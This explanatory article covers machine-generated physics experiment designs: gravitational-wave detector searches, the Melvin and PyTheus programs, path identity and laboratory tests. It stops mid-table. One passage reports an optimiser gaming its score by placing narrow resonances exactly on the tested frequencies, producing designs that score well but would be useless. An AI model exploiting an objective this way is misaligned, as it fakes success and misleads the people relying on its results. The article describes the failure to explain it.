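# Machine-Generated Scientific Designs That Researchers Cannot Yet Explain: How They Are Verified and How Far They Can Be Trusted

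## How a machine proposes a design, and what it means not to understand it

Automated experimental design uses computer search to work out the layout of an experiment, an instrument or an electronic device. Scientists have long let computers adjust the settings of apparatus that people had already laid out. In automated design, the program also chooses which parts to use and how to connect them. Physicists have tried this for quantum optics experiments (which study single photons and small groups of photons), microscopes, and detectors for particles and gravitational waves. Engineers have tried it for circuits and antennas. Some of the resulting designs outperform the best human ones, at least in simulation, and some of those puzzled the people who wrote the search program.

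### The search

Researchers first list the components a machine can use and set limits on the design. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) looked for new ways to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space-time from colliding black holes. Their list contained lasers, mirrors, beamsplitters (partly transparent mirrors that divide a beam in two) and a few more specialised optical parts. To rule out unrealistic designs, they allowed no suspended mirror heavier than 200 kilograms, no light path longer than 4 kilometres and no element with an optical loss below 5 parts per million.

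The design space is the set of all designs that one can build from such a list within such limits. Each design has a topology, meaning which components it contains and how they connect, and a set of parameters, which are adjustable numbers such as a mirror's reflectivity or a laser's power.

Topologies multiply very fast. Krenn and colleagues give a rough count for one laser and a handful of optical elements, leaving out layouts in which light runs round a ring. Take *n* beamsplitters and *m* mirrors. Each beamsplitter can face one of two ways, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. The first beamsplitter can go in only one place, the second in three, the third in five, and so on, which gives 1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2*n* − 1). The beamsplitters then leave 3*n* + 1 stretches of beam on which to put the mirrors, and several mirrors may share a stretch. The total is

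2ⁿ × [1 × 3 × 5 × … × (2*n* − 1)] × C(3*n* + *m*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With three elements in all, this comes to 1 layout without beamsplitters, 20 with one, 84 with two and 120 with three: 225 topologies. Five elements give 59,759, and eight give more than a billion. Every one of these carries its own continuous range of parameters. Krenn and colleagues concede that many of the layouts will perform alike or be useless as detectors, but nobody can go through them by hand to find out.

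The program therefore needs a score. People write an objective function, a formula that turns the behaviour of a design into a single number; when the program has to make that number small, they call it a loss. The loss for the gravitational wave detectors has this form:

loss = −(sensitivity) + α × (damage penalty) + β × (bleaching penalty).

The sensitivity term adds up, on a logarithmic scale, how well the detector responds across a chosen band of frequencies. The damage penalty stays close to zero until the light passing through any mirror or beamsplitter exceeds about 5 kilowatts, then jumps. The bleaching penalty jumps in the same way once more than about 10 milliwatts reach a light sensor. Krenn and colleagues set the weights α and β by trial and error.

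Calculating the formula's value for a given design requires a simulator, a program that computes from known physics how the design would behave. The researchers used Finesse, an open-source simulator for interferometers, which are instruments that compare beams of light by letting them overlap. The procedure then runs in a loop. The search program alters the design, the simulator computes its behaviour, the objective function scores it, and the search program keeps or drops the change.

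A program can choose the next change to a design in several ways. *Exploring the Boundaries of Differentiable Radiation Transport and Detector Simulation* (2026), a paper on particle detectors, lists those used in its field. Gradient methods calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then adjust all the parameters at once in the direction that improves it. Where the simulator is too slow or cannot supply that information, researchers train a surrogate model, a neural network that approximates the simulator and runs faster. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the designs already scored and uses it to pick the next one worth simulating. It suits problems with few parameters and simulations that need a lot of computing. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of designs and replace the poor ones with altered copies of the good ones.

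Most of these programs are optimisers or evolutionary searches and have little in common with chatbots. A language model learns from a vast body of text and produces a likely continuation, whereas the task here, Krenn told the South Tyrolean news site stol.it, is one gigantic optimisation problem. There are recent exceptions. *GRACE* (Hill and Ryoo, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes a request in ordinary language and proposes changes to the shape or materials of a particle detector. It tests them first in fast approximate models and then, where computing resources allow, in Geant4, a much more detailed simulation of particles passing through matter. Hill and Ryoo ran the agent on historical experiments and found that its suggestions pointed towards upgrades that physicists already considered priorities. This is a loose version of a known-answer test, which checks a design program on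 a problem whose best solution is already known. Even here, the language model only proposes candidate designs, and a simulator scores them.

Gradient methods have difficulty with topology because they work by small adjustments, and a mirror is either present or absent. Krenn and colleagues got around this with a large template, a grid of beamsplitters with four mirrors around each. A mirror that lets all light through has the same effect as no mirror, so the program can move smoothly from one topology to another by tuning the template's parameters. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of them. The alternative is to run two searches, an outer one that swaps components in and out and an inner one that tunes each resulting design.

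The designs from such a search usually contain many parts that do not affect performance, so the last step is to remove them. In the gravitational wave work, a program set the transmission of each mirror to its maximum or minimum and kept the new setting if the sensitivity hardly changed. This typically removed most of the lasers, and people then studied what remained.

The loop also has a characteristic failure. The program improves only the score, so it can produce designs that score well without serving their purpose. Finesse computed the sensitivity of each detector at 100 separate frequencies within the band. When Krenn and colleagues used fewer, the search returned detectors with extremely narrow resonances placed exactly on the tested frequencies. Such a detector scores well but would be of little use for a real signal, which does not keep to those frequencies. A design that scores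 well by using a gap in the simulator or the objective function is called an exploit. This one was easy to fix by testing more frequencies, but somebody had to look at the designs and notice the problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* (2025) says in a subheading that the humans are still "doing a lot of baby-sitting".

### When the procedure can succeed

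Krenn and colleagues expect the method to work in other fields that have an enormous search space, a reliable and reasonably fast simulator, and a well-defined objective function.

A large design space is the easiest of these conditions to meet, as the count above suggests. Size matters because in a small space, experts have probably already found the best design, or an exhaustive search would find it.

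The simulator's reliability matters more in a search than in ordinary use. A small error in the physics gives an engineer who simulates one design a slightly wrong answer, but a program that compares millions of candidates will tend to pick those whose performance the simulator overestimates. The simulator also leaves some physics out altogether. *ESQUERANTO* (Armezzani, Jaouni and colleagues, 2026) argues that the range of designs a search can discover depends as much on the physical model as on the search algorithm. Existing programs each cover one area: Finesse handles interferometers with coupled cavities, others handle photon counting, and others handle the spreading and focusing of beams in a microscope. None of them can fully simulate a design that relies on two of these at once. For instance, lenses and travel through free space change the shape of a light beam. This can make two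 initially distinguishable photons partly alike, which alters how they interfere. A program that tracks only the number of photons in each path cannot represent this, so no search that uses it will find an experiment based on the effect.

To save time, researchers may also have the machine optimize a substitute for their real objective. In *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems*, Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026) discuss the magnetic shield of SHiP, a proposed experiment at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. The shield has to sweep unwanted particles called muons away from the detector so that they don't obscure rare signals. The physicists mainly care how clearly the signal stands out, but calculating that for every candidate design takes a lot of computation. An earlier team therefore scored shields with a simpler formula that weighted each muon by the harm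 it was likely to do. Dorigo and colleagues call this substitute well motivated, but they find that such shortcuts often improve on the baseline (the human design used for comparison) while still falling short of the best attainable result.

The same work offers a reason why a search might beat experienced people at all. Let *h* stand for the hardware settings of an experiment and *s* for the settings of the software that analyses its data, and let the loss be

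*f*(*h*, *s*) = A(*h*) + B(*s*) + *h*ᵀM*s*.

If the matrix M is zero, a team can choose the best hardware first and the best software afterwards and lose nothing. If M is not zero, the best hardware generally depends on the software, so a team that fixes one first can end up with good hardware and good software that perform only moderately well together. Large projects nearly always work in such stages. Searching over both at once avoids the stages, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best pair either.

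It is worth noticing that none of the three conditions asks anyone to understand the result.

### Where researchers have used it, and what they have built

The broadest recent survey is a review by J. Klimesch and colleagues, "Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence", which *Nature* published on 2 September 2026. The University of Vienna announced the review in strong terms in *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, saying that in various areas of physics, AI can propose experiments that give more precise results than those designed by people. A fuller account at stol.it mentions improvements to fusion reactors, ideas for particle detectors and proposals for more sensitive gravitational wave detectors. It also quotes Philipp Haslinger, who heads the electron microscopy centre at TU Wien. He considers his field promising because electron microscopists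 are only beginning to work systematically with quantum effects such as entanglement (a link between particles whose measured correlations are stronger than any classical cause allows), and human intuition there is often weak.

Techno-Science's *AI now designs unexpected physics experiments*, a short popular summary, adds quantum optics and antennas for detecting neutrinos to the list. It is worded more carefully than the announcement, saying that the machine's designs "match or exceed" those of specialists in several of the studies under review. It adds that laboratories later built some of these designs, but does not say which.

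Computer-made designs have gone furthest in quantum optics, where Armezzani and colleagues report that experimenters have carried out several. The gravitational wave detectors of Krenn and colleagues exist only in simulation. Particle physics has further to go in designing a whole experiment, from materials to data analysis, in a single optimisation. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026), a paper on AI in fundamental physics, describes this approach as still at an early stage. This order is not surprising, because a quantum optics group can rearrange parts it already owns on a laboratory table, whereas a detector with arms several kilometres long costs too much to build just to test a program's design.

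### Three ways of not understanding

In discussions of AI in science, "we do not understand it" usually refers to a trained neural network. *AI's black box problem* (Malone, 2026) describes this worry in particle physics, where a network picks patterns out of collision data and researchers may struggle to say how it reached a particular result. A machine-made design is opaque in a different way. Researchers have a complete parts list with a value for every setting, and the equations that govern the parts are in textbooks, but they may still not understand why the design works.

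Researchers lack an explanation of the design in a fairly demanding sense of the word. Such an explanation would say why the design works and let an expert predict how it will behave after a change without running the full calculation. For example, the expert could say what will happen if a certain mirror becomes a little more transparent, without having to run a simulation to find out.

Researchers can often compute the output of such a design even though nobody can say why it works. Krenn told stol.it that one can check by calculation that a new setup does better and still not be able to put the reason into words. This ignorance is fairly limited, because the physics in the simulator accounts for everything the simulated design does, and any group with the parts list and the program can repeat the calculation. David Sutherland, a theoretical physicist at the University of Glasgow, told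 Malone that he ranks reproducibility above interpretability. He was talking about trained models, which may require the data, code, architecture and training conditions to reproduce, so by his standard an unexplained optical layout fares better than most neural networks.

In other cases researchers find an explanation later. Krenn and colleagues stripped down three of their detectors and traced the performance to effects that physicists mostly knew already but had not tried combining in those ways. A better-known case involves Melvin, an earlier program of Krenn's for quantum experiments. Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived* recounts that in 2016 he thought a programming error had produced one of Melvin's solutions, before he worked out what it did. These cases show that a design can be unexplained for only its first few weeks,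 though they do not establish that every design will eventually be understood.

The last and more troubling possibility is that a device may work for reasons the simulator does not contain. This can happen when a program tests its candidates on real hardware, as in a well-known experiment that evolved a circuit directly on a chip. It can also happen when someone builds a simulated design and it performs well for a reason other than the one computed. Researchers then cannot fall back on the calculation, because running it again gives the wrong answer or none. They have only a measurement of one device, and they do not know whether a second copy, or the same copy at a higher temperature, would perform the same way.

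### What people claim for a design

Statements about machine-made designs also combine claims that need separate evidence: that a design works in simulation, that it works once built, and that it is better than the best human design.

*Principles and Techniques for Agentic Research in Experimental Physics* (2026), a paper from the University of Maryland, gives examples of several stages. It covers AI agents that assist physicists, which are related to the searches above, and the same distinctions apply. In one case study, the agent's work produced a candidate sequence of control pulses that improves simulated performance by more than a factor of ten. Another produced a microwave waveguide design ready for fabrication, meaning that it fits the limits of the workshop and the experiment. In a third, the agent helped set up a working spectrometer and reached a frequency precision of about 1 hertz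 on the live instrument. All three results are useful, but only the third is a claim about how equipment actually behaved.

A simulated result is only as good as the simulator, and it holds only for parts that match their specification exactly. Tolerance analysis partly addresses deviations from specification by computing how small ones change performance, but it cannot address errors in the simulator because it uses the same one. Krenn and colleagues say that their detectors still need detailed study of controllability, thermal noise and optical loss, and they list thermal distortion and more complicated beam shapes among the effects that future searches should include. A working device is subject to every physical effect, including those a simulator omits, so testing it settles such matters, but only for that device under the conditions of the test.

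Whether the design beats the best human one depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Krenn and colleagues compared their detectors with Voyager, a human plan for the next generation of LIGO, the American observatory that first detected gravitational waves. Voyager is an all-purpose instrument, so a design optimised for a narrow band of frequencies would have an unfair advantage over it. To correct for this, they had an optimiser retune more than 50 of Voyager's parameters for each band without changing its topology. In the band from 10 to 30 hertz, their best design improved on the original Voyager by a factor of up to 9.5 and on the retuned version by a factor of 2.2. Most of the apparent gain came from better settings, which the human layout could also have used, so only the smaller figure measures the new topology's contribution.

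## Melvin: a quantum optics setup first taken for a program error

Krenn wrote Melvin, the earlier program that produced a solution he found puzzling, at the University of Vienna because he and his colleagues, including Anton Zeilinger, could not come up with a design themselves. There was therefore no human design to compare Melvin's with.

They wanted to produce a Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger (GHZ) state, a form of entanglement between three or more particles that Zeilinger and two co-authors described in 1989. In the simplest version three photons have two levels each, 0 and 1, and a measurement finds all three in 0 or all three in 1. Zeilinger's group made that version in the late 1990s and described it in *Observation of three-photon Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger entanglement*. The new target had three levels per photon:

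(|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩) / √3.

The group used orbital angular momentum for the levels. This is a twist in the light wave that comes in whole-number steps. Erhard, Malik and colleagues explain in *Experimental GHZ Entanglement beyond Qubits* (2017) that physicists had a general recipe for entangling more particles but none for giving each particle more levels. The group tried to exploit the symmetry of the state and to draw analogies with the two-level experiments, but neither approach worked. According to Scientific American, they spent weeks in late 2013 drawing setups on blackboards and calculating the results, and every setup failed.

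### How Melvin searches

Krenn first automated the calculation and then the drawing. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Malik and colleagues, 2015) describes the resulting program, Melvin. Every virtual experiment starts with two crystals that each occasionally turn laser light into a pair of entangled photons. Melvin randomly picks beamsplitters, mirrors, prisms, holograms (which add twist to a photon) and parity sorters (which separate even twists from odd ones), and places them in any of six light paths. This allows roughly 10¹⁵ configurations.

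The program then computes the quantum state that leaves the setup, treating each element as a replacement rule. A beamsplitter, for example, turns a photon with twist ℓ in path *a* into an equal combination of two possibilities. The photon either crosses to path *b* and keeps its twist, or stays in *a* with twist −ℓ, because reflection reverses the twist. Applying the rules one after another gives an exact formula for the output. Melvin keeps only the part of the formula in which four detectors each receive one photon. One photon serves as a trigger, and the other three carry the state of interest.

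If that state meets the criteria, the program removes unnecessary elements and reports the setup. It can also add the setup to its toolbox as a new element. A second task was to find setups that rotate a set of photon states in a cycle. Without reusing setups this way, Melvin found no three-step or eight-step cycle in 250 hours. When it could reuse them, all ten runs found the three-step cycle within three hours and the eight-step cycle within eight hours.

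*Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022), a textbook account, describes Melvin as relying heavily on random search. Melvin still found a design for the three-level GHZ state, and *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) reports that this took about five hours of processor time. Besides the two crystals, the design needs only a parity sorter, a reflection, a hologram that shifts the twist by two units, and a beamsplitter.

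In about 150 hours on a laptop, Melvin produced 51 setups for different kinds of entanglement. Some of their features looked odd but soon made sense. In 50 of the 51, one of the four photon paths ran straight from its crystal to a detector without mixing with any other. The group worked out that this keeps all four detectors from firing together when one crystal emits two photon pairs and the other emits none. Melvin also used beamsplitters to throw away half the light, because its toolbox contained no filters.

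### The solution that should not have existed

One result was harder to explain. The group had asked for any setup that entangled three photons in a new way. They classified the results by three numbers, one for each photon, giving how many of its levels take part in the entanglement. The three-level GHZ state, for example, is (3, 3, 3). Each crystal emitted pairs entangled in three levels, so Krenn reasoned that two pairs could give at most 3 × 3 = 9. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger report that about 50,000 hours of processor time produced 21 different structures. Twenty were within that limit, but the other, (10, 6, 6), exceeded it.

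Krenn took this solution for a program error. According to Scientific American, he was puzzling over it in early 2016. In a first-hand account that Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected in *AI Finds A Way*, Krenn dates the search task to March 2014 and says he understood the result after a few days of discussion with Zeilinger. The two accounts agree on the reasoning, but their dates are hard to reconcile.

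It was sensible for Krenn to suspect a bug, because he had an argument that ten was impossible and Melvin had calculated ten. The calculation could be checked, since people can read Melvin's formulas at every intermediate step. The mistake was in the argument for a limit of nine, which counted only one of the three ways four photons can arise. It assumed that each crystal emits one pair, but the first crystal can also emit two pairs, or the second can. Melvin's starting formula, printed in the supplement to Krenn and colleagues' 2015 paper, contains all three possibilities, and the setup that gave ten combined them in one quantum state.

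To see why that raises the limit, one needs an idea that physicists had worked out in the early 1990s.

### Two sources and no way to tell which one fired

Quantum mechanics assigns every possible course of events an amplitude, a complex number whose squared size gives the probability. When several courses lead to the same outcome, one adds their amplitudes and then squares the size of the sum. If anything in the world could reveal which course was taken, one instead squares the size of each amplitude and then adds the results.

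Take two crystals in a row, each of which would emit 1,000 photon pairs a second on its own. Line them up so that both photons from the first crystal pass through the second and continue along exactly the paths that the second crystal's own photons take. A pair arriving at the detectors then carries no trace of its origin. Let φ be the phase between the two possibilities, which the experimenter sets by slightly changing the length of a path between the crystals. The rate is

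1,000 × |1 + e^(iφ)|² = 2,000 × (1 + cos φ) pairs per second.

With φ = 0 this gives 4,000 pairs, twice what two independent crystals would produce. With φ = π it gives none, although either crystal alone would still emit pairs. Zeilinger and three colleagues performed this experiment in 1994. Physicists call the arrangement path identity. In *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity*, Hochrainer, Lahiri and colleagues (2021) stress that information about which crystal produced a pair never exists, rather than being erased by the experimenter.

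Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel had done something similar in 1991 with only one photon of each pair. When they overlapped those photons' paths, the partner photons began to interfere, although the partners' own paths remained separate. Blocking the shared path between the crystals stopped the interference, even though the interfering photons never travelled along that path.

Melvin's outlier is a many-photon experiment related to that one. It has two crystals inside an interferometer, but it acts like a setup with more than two crystals whose output paths overlap. Which crystal produced the photons becomes another property that can be part of the entanglement, and the count of nine did not include it.

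The group used the program to isolate the principle, removing parts from its toolbox as well as from the design. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) describe the steps in an appendix to *Entanglement by Path Identity*. They first let Melvin use several crystals with overlapping paths, and took away the beamsplitters and every other means of making photons interact. Melvin still found highly entangled states. They then reduced the problem to two levels per photon and no trigger, and Melvin again found a solution. This setup was simple enough for them to see what made it work.

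Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger write that the Melvin team did not know the 1991 technique before the discovery. Krenn says this is true of him, but it can hardly be true of the whole team, because the Melvin paper cites Zou, Wang and Mandel in a list of effects that the program might explore one day, and Zeilinger had helped to invent the 1994 version. But nobody had recognised the old technique inside a setup for entangling many photons.

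### What people made of it

Once they had the principle, the researchers designed new experiments by hand. The simplest has four crystals and four paths, *a* to *d*. Two crystals emit horizontally polarised photon pairs, one into *a* and *c* and the other into *b* and *d*. The other two emit vertically polarised pairs, one into *a* and *b* and the other into *c* and *d*. All four detectors can click only if both horizontal crystals fire or both vertical ones do. If one of each fires, two photons enter the same path and another path is left empty. Because there is no way to tell whether the horizontal or vertical crystals fired, the output is |HHHH⟩ + |VVVV⟩, a four-photon GHZ state made from initially unentangled pairs.

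Four paths can be paired in a third way, *a* with *d* and *b* with *c*. With six crystals in three layers and holograms between the layers, the photons from each layer carry a different twist, and the setup produces a three-level GHZ state of four photons. The scheme stops at three levels for four photons because there is no fourth way to pair four paths. Krenn and colleagues extended it to more photons and, for two photons, to any entangled state with any number of levels.

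This is an explanation in the demanding sense because it can be used to predict the effect of a change. Suppose the paths overlap imperfectly, so that only a fraction *T* of the amplitude gets through in each of the four. The horizontal term is then multiplied by *T*⁴, while the vertical term does not change. At *T* = 0.9, the horizontal amplitude falls to about 66% of the vertical one. The state becomes unbalanced but stays coherent, and turning down the laser at the vertical crystals restores the balance.

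The group later found a connection with graph theory, the study of points joined by lines. Krenn recalls that, as they added photon sources, the number of ways to combine them ran 1, 1, 6, 6240. They looked the numbers up in an online encyclopedia of integer sequences and found a known series from graph theory. Each path corresponds to a point and each crystal to a line, and a click in every detector corresponds to a set of lines that touches every point exactly once. Later design programs, including PyTheus, search among such graphs.

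Opinions differ on how much credit the program deserves. Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist at Toronto who did not take part, told Scientific American that to his knowledge nobody had thought of the generalisation in the intervening decades, and that perhaps nobody ever would have. Eric Cavalcanti of Griffith University replied, in effect, that such programs are still far from having new ideas or concepts. Both seem partly right, since the program produced one strange instance and people found the concept in it. Some of the concept was also older than the group first suggested. They wrote in 2016 that nobody had yet explored the 1991 idea as a way to generate entanglement, but in a later review Hochrainer and colleagues credited Lucien Hardy with proposing a two-photon source of this kind in 1992. The extension to many photons and many levels was new.

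### What the laboratories measured

According to the textbook account, about a dozen experiments in several laboratories came out of Melvin. The best documented is the three-level GHZ state that the program was written for. Erhard and colleagues built it without path identity, using the same few elements that Melvin had listed, and they could say what each was for. Two crystals with three possibilities each give nine combinations, and a GHZ state needs only three of them. The parity sorter eliminates four of the other six, the rest of the arrangement stops a fifth from reaching all four detectors, and interference between two photons at the beamsplitter cancels the sixth.

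In the laboratory, that last cancellation was 83.4% complete. The experiment ran for 378 hours and recorded 1,652 events in which all four detectors clicked, a little over four an hour. From these the group calculated a fidelity (overlap with the ideal state) of 75.2% ± 2.9 points. No state with a lesser form of entanglement can exceed 66.7%. After subtraction of accidental counts, the result was about three standard deviations above that limit, which is enough to establish the entanglement, but only by a small margin. The group also estimated that their state would score 6.26 ± 0.25 on a stricter test, in which the theories that quantum mechanics contradicts allow at most 6.

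*On-chip quantum interference between the origins of a multi-photon state* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested path identity itself. Krenn was a co-author, but the design came from theory developed after Melvin. The experiment extends the two-crystal experiment of 1994 to four sources. Either of two pairs of sources can supply the four photons, and the combined amplitude is proportional to 1 + e^(iθ). Changing the relative phase θ should therefore make the rate of fourfold detections rise and fall while each source emits photon pairs at a steady rate.

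An arrangement like this on an optical table would have to stay still to within a tiny fraction of a hair's breadth for hours, so the team put all four sources on a silicon chip. They measured the strength of the oscillation by its visibility, the difference between the highest and lowest counts divided by their sum. It was 66.7% and 70.7% in two runs and 78.3% in a third at lower laser power, where they estimated that their equipment could reach at most 84%. The pair counts stayed nearly constant. One of them varied with a visibility of about 16%, which the team attributed to imperfect filtering. That variation is too small to account for the fourfold signal.

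The oscillation's frequency is perhaps better evidence than its size. Each source on this chip uses two laser photons to make a pair. The theory predicts that shifting the laser's phase at one source makes the clicks oscillate twice as fast as shifting the phase of a single emitted photon, and that shifting it at two sources makes them oscillate four times as fast. Feng and colleagues observed both of these predicted frequencies.

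Neither experiment built the ten-dimensional setup that had looked like a bug. The evidence for it is still the calculation, which uses only standard rules for crystals, beamsplitters and holograms. That calculation was already sound when Krenn doubted it, though he had no explanation for the result and, for a while, had a mistaken argument against it. Finding the explanation left Melvin's output unchanged, but it refuted that argument and gave the group a family of further experiments.

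## PyTheus: an unfamiliar way to entangle photons, tested in Nanjing

Krenn and his colleagues had to analyse Melvin's designs at length to explain them, partly because the program did not favour designs that people could easily read. The graphs that grew out of that work gave them a better way to describe experiments. *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues, 2022) presents an open-source program that searches among such graphs, and a hundred experiments it found. Krenn thought at first that one of the designs must be wrong, but physicists in Nanjing have since built it.

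### Experiments as graphs

In a PyTheus graph, a point (vertex) usually represents a photon path that ends at a detector. A line (edge) usually represents a source that can emit a pair of photons, one into each of the two paths it joins. The edge's weight is the amplitude for that pair, and the colour at each end gives the state of the photon there, such as horizontal (H) or vertical (V) polarisation.

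The sources fire rarely and at random, so experimenters keep only the events in which every detector registers one photon. On the graph, such an event corresponds to a perfect matching, a set of edges that touches every vertex exactly once. The amplitude of a matching is the product of its edge weights. When several matchings leave the photons in the same states, their amplitudes add and may cancel.

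The four-crystal experiment that the group designed by hand after Melvin makes a simple example. Its graph is a square. Two opposite edges, *ac* and *bd*, are horizontal at both ends, and the other two, *ab* and *cd*, are vertical. There are two perfect matchings, so the detected state is

*w*(*ac*) *w*(*bd*) |HHHH⟩ + *w*(*ab*) *w*(*cd*) |VVVV⟩,

where *w* is the weight of an edge. Equal weights give the four-photon GHZ state.

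Graphs also make some obstacles easy to see. A three-level GHZ state of six photons needs three matchings that share no edge, one for each level. Mathematicians have proved that in any graph with more than four vertices, three such matchings come with at least one more, which adds an unwanted term. In one graph that Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues show, the wanted terms have amplitude *k*²*w* and the unwanted one has *w*³, so an experimenter can suppress it by making *w* smaller than *k*. But *w* must stay above *k*², or the signal is lost among events with an extra photon pair, whose amplitude is about *k*⁴. PyTheus found a different solution, which adds two ancillary photons that experimenters detect but do not need in the final state, and gives some edges negative weights so that the unwanted terms cancel exactly.

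### From a full graph to a small one

PyTheus starts with every edge that the user allows. Four photons with two polarisations each give six pairs of vertices with four colourings per pair, so the graph has 24 edges and 48 perfect matchings. With six photons, it has 60 edges and 960 perfect matchings.

The program computes the state |ψ⟩ that the whole graph would produce and compares it with the target |*t*⟩ through the fidelity,

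*F* = |⟨*t*|ψ⟩|²,

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. It then adjusts all the weights together by a gradient method to reduce the mismatch, 1 − *F*. Melvin could not use gradients because it swapped whole components in and out. In PyTheus an edge with weight zero is the same as no edge, so the search can move smoothly between topologies, much as the gravitational wave search did with fully transparent mirrors.

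A graph that reaches the target usually still has too many edges for anyone to understand. As part of its search, PyTheus therefore removes edges and retunes the remaining weights, repeating this until removing any other edge would raise the loss too much. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues concede that it is usually hard to tell whether a simpler graph exists, but they say that for several results they could hardly avoid seeing why the design worked.

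The calculation is approximate because it ignores events in which the sources emit more pairs than the experiment needs. These events are rare with a weak laser, but a real experiment will always contain some.

### Swapping without its two ingredients

One task was to entangle two photons that had never met and had no common source. Physicists already had a method, entanglement swapping, which Marek Żukowski, Zeilinger and two colleagues proposed in 1993. *Quantum information* (2021) credits Bernard Yurke and David Stoler with suggesting the effect a year earlier.

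Swapping starts with two entangled pairs. Photons 1 and 2 come from one source and photons 3 and 4 from another, and each pair is in the state |HH⟩ + |VV⟩, leaving out the constant in front. If one multiplies the two states together and groups the outer photons and the inner photons, the result is

|HH⟩₁₄|HH⟩₂₃ + |HV⟩₁₄|HV⟩₂₃ + |VH⟩₁₄|VH⟩₂₃ + |VV⟩₁₄|VV⟩₂₃.

Somebody in the middle then performs a Bell-state measurement on photons 2 and 3. The measurement determines which of four entangled states the two photons are in, without revealing the polarisation of either. If the result is |HH⟩ + |VV⟩, photons 1 and 4 end up in that state too. The other three results leave them in other entangled states. The people at the two ends have to learn the result before they can see the correlations between photons 1 and 4. As *Entanglement and the Path Integral* (2022) explains, these correlations cancel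 completely when averaged over all four results.

Swapping therefore needs entanglement at the start and an entangling measurement in the middle. To look for alternatives, the group gave PyTheus an entangled state of the two outer photons as its target and forbade any edge between their vertices, because such an edge would represent a common source. Quanta Magazine reports that Krenn's student Sören Arlt got back a layout that looked nothing like the 1993 one. It had no entangled pairs and no Bell-state measurement. "I was convinced that it must be wrong," Krenn said. His group then confirmed through a separate mathematical analysis that the design would entangle the photons.

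Krenn's argument against Melvin's result was specific but contained a mistake. With PyTheus, he seems mainly to have had an expectation, which many physicists shared. *Entangling independent particles by path identity* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2024), the report of the Nanjing experiment, describes a long-standing belief that entangling particles without a common past requires first creating entanglement and then measuring it.

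### The four sources, case by case

The design has four sources, P₁ to P₄, and uses path identity, the principle that the group had extracted from Melvin's odd solution. Each source can emit one horizontal and one vertical photon, which are not entangled with each other. Path 1 leads to Alice and path 4 to Bob, while the ancillary photons travel along paths 2 and 3. Rotators in paths 1 and 4 turn the horizontal photons from P₁ and P₂ vertical. After that,

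- P₁ puts V in path 1 and V in path 3;
- P₂ puts V in path 2 and V in path 4;
- P₃ puts H in path 1 and V in path 2;
- P₄ puts V in path 3 and H in path 4.

No source feeds both Alice and Bob. Four photons require two emissions, and there are six ways for two different sources to fire:

| Sources that fire | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P₁ and P₂ | V | V | V | V |
| P₃ and P₄ | H | V | V | H |
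| P₁ and P₃ | H, V | V | V | none |
| P₁ and P₄ | V | none | V, V | H |
| P₂ and P₃ | H | V, V | none | V |
| P₂ and P₄ | none | V | V | H, V |

A single source can also fire twice, but that fills only two paths. If ε₁ to ε₄ are the amplitudes for the four sources to emit, the output state that Wang and colleagues derive is

|ψ⟩ = ε₁ε₂ |VVVV⟩₁₂₃₄ + ε₃ε₄ |HVVH⟩₁₂₃₄
 + ε₁ε₃ |HV⟩₁|VV⟩₂₃ + √2 ε₁ε₄ |VH⟩₁₄|V²⟩₃
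 + √2 ε₂ε₃ |HV⟩₁₄|V²⟩₂ + ε₂ε₄ |HV⟩₄|VV⟩₂₃.

Here |HV⟩₁ means one horizontal and one vertical photon in path 1, and |V²⟩₃ means two vertical photons in path 3. The factor √2 is the usual one for two identical photons in the same path.

Now keep only the events with one photon in each path. The last four terms drop out, since each of them leaves some path empty. With equal amplitudes ε, what remains is

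ε² (|HH⟩ + |VV⟩)₁₄ |VV⟩₂₃.

Photons 1 and 4 are in a maximally entangled state. Photons 2 and 3 are vertical in both of the remaining cases, so they carry no record of which two sources fired. If they did, Alice and Bob would have an ordinary mixture of HH and VV events, with no entanglement.

Drawn as a graph, the design is a square with edges 1–3, 2–4, 1–2 and 3–4. The graph of the hand-made GHZ experiment differs only in its colours. Krenn's group had published nearly the whole layout in 2016 without recognising it as an alternative to swapping. The program's contribution was to connect a familiar arrangement of sources with a task nobody had thought to use it for.

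### The experiment

Wang and colleagues made all four sources from one crystal. An optical element split each laser pulse into two parallel beams, which served as P₁ and P₂ when they passed through the crystal and could create photon pairs there. Mirrors sent the beams and any photons back through the crystal, where the returning beams served as P₃ and P₄. The team moved the mirrors until photons from the first pass coincided in time with those from the second. They also added another crystal to correct a sideways shift that would have revealed where a photon came from.

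The phase between the two remaining terms determines which entangled state Alice and Bob get. The team varied it by changing the phase of the ancillary photons from the first pass and measured how often the outer photons had particular diagonal polarisations. The counts rose and fell with a visibility of 77% to 81%. An enclosure kept the apparatus fairly steady, but the data still show some drift.

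They then tested the entanglement with a Bell inequality. Alice and Bob each set a polariser to one of two angles. For each of the four combinations, the correlation *E* is the fraction of events with matching results minus the fraction with opposite results. To get the Bell parameter *S*, they added three of these correlations, subtracted the fourth (Alice at 0° and Bob at 67.5°), and took the absolute value.

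The value can be at most 2 in theories where each photon carries its results from the start and nothing done at one end affects the other. Quantum mechanics allows up to 2√2, about 2.83.

| Alice | Bob | Measured *E* | Ideal *E* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 22.5° | 0.549 ± 0.054 | 0.707 |
| 0° | 67.5° | −0.612 ± 0.053 | −0.707 |
| 45° | 22.5° | 0.653 ± 0.050 | 0.707 |
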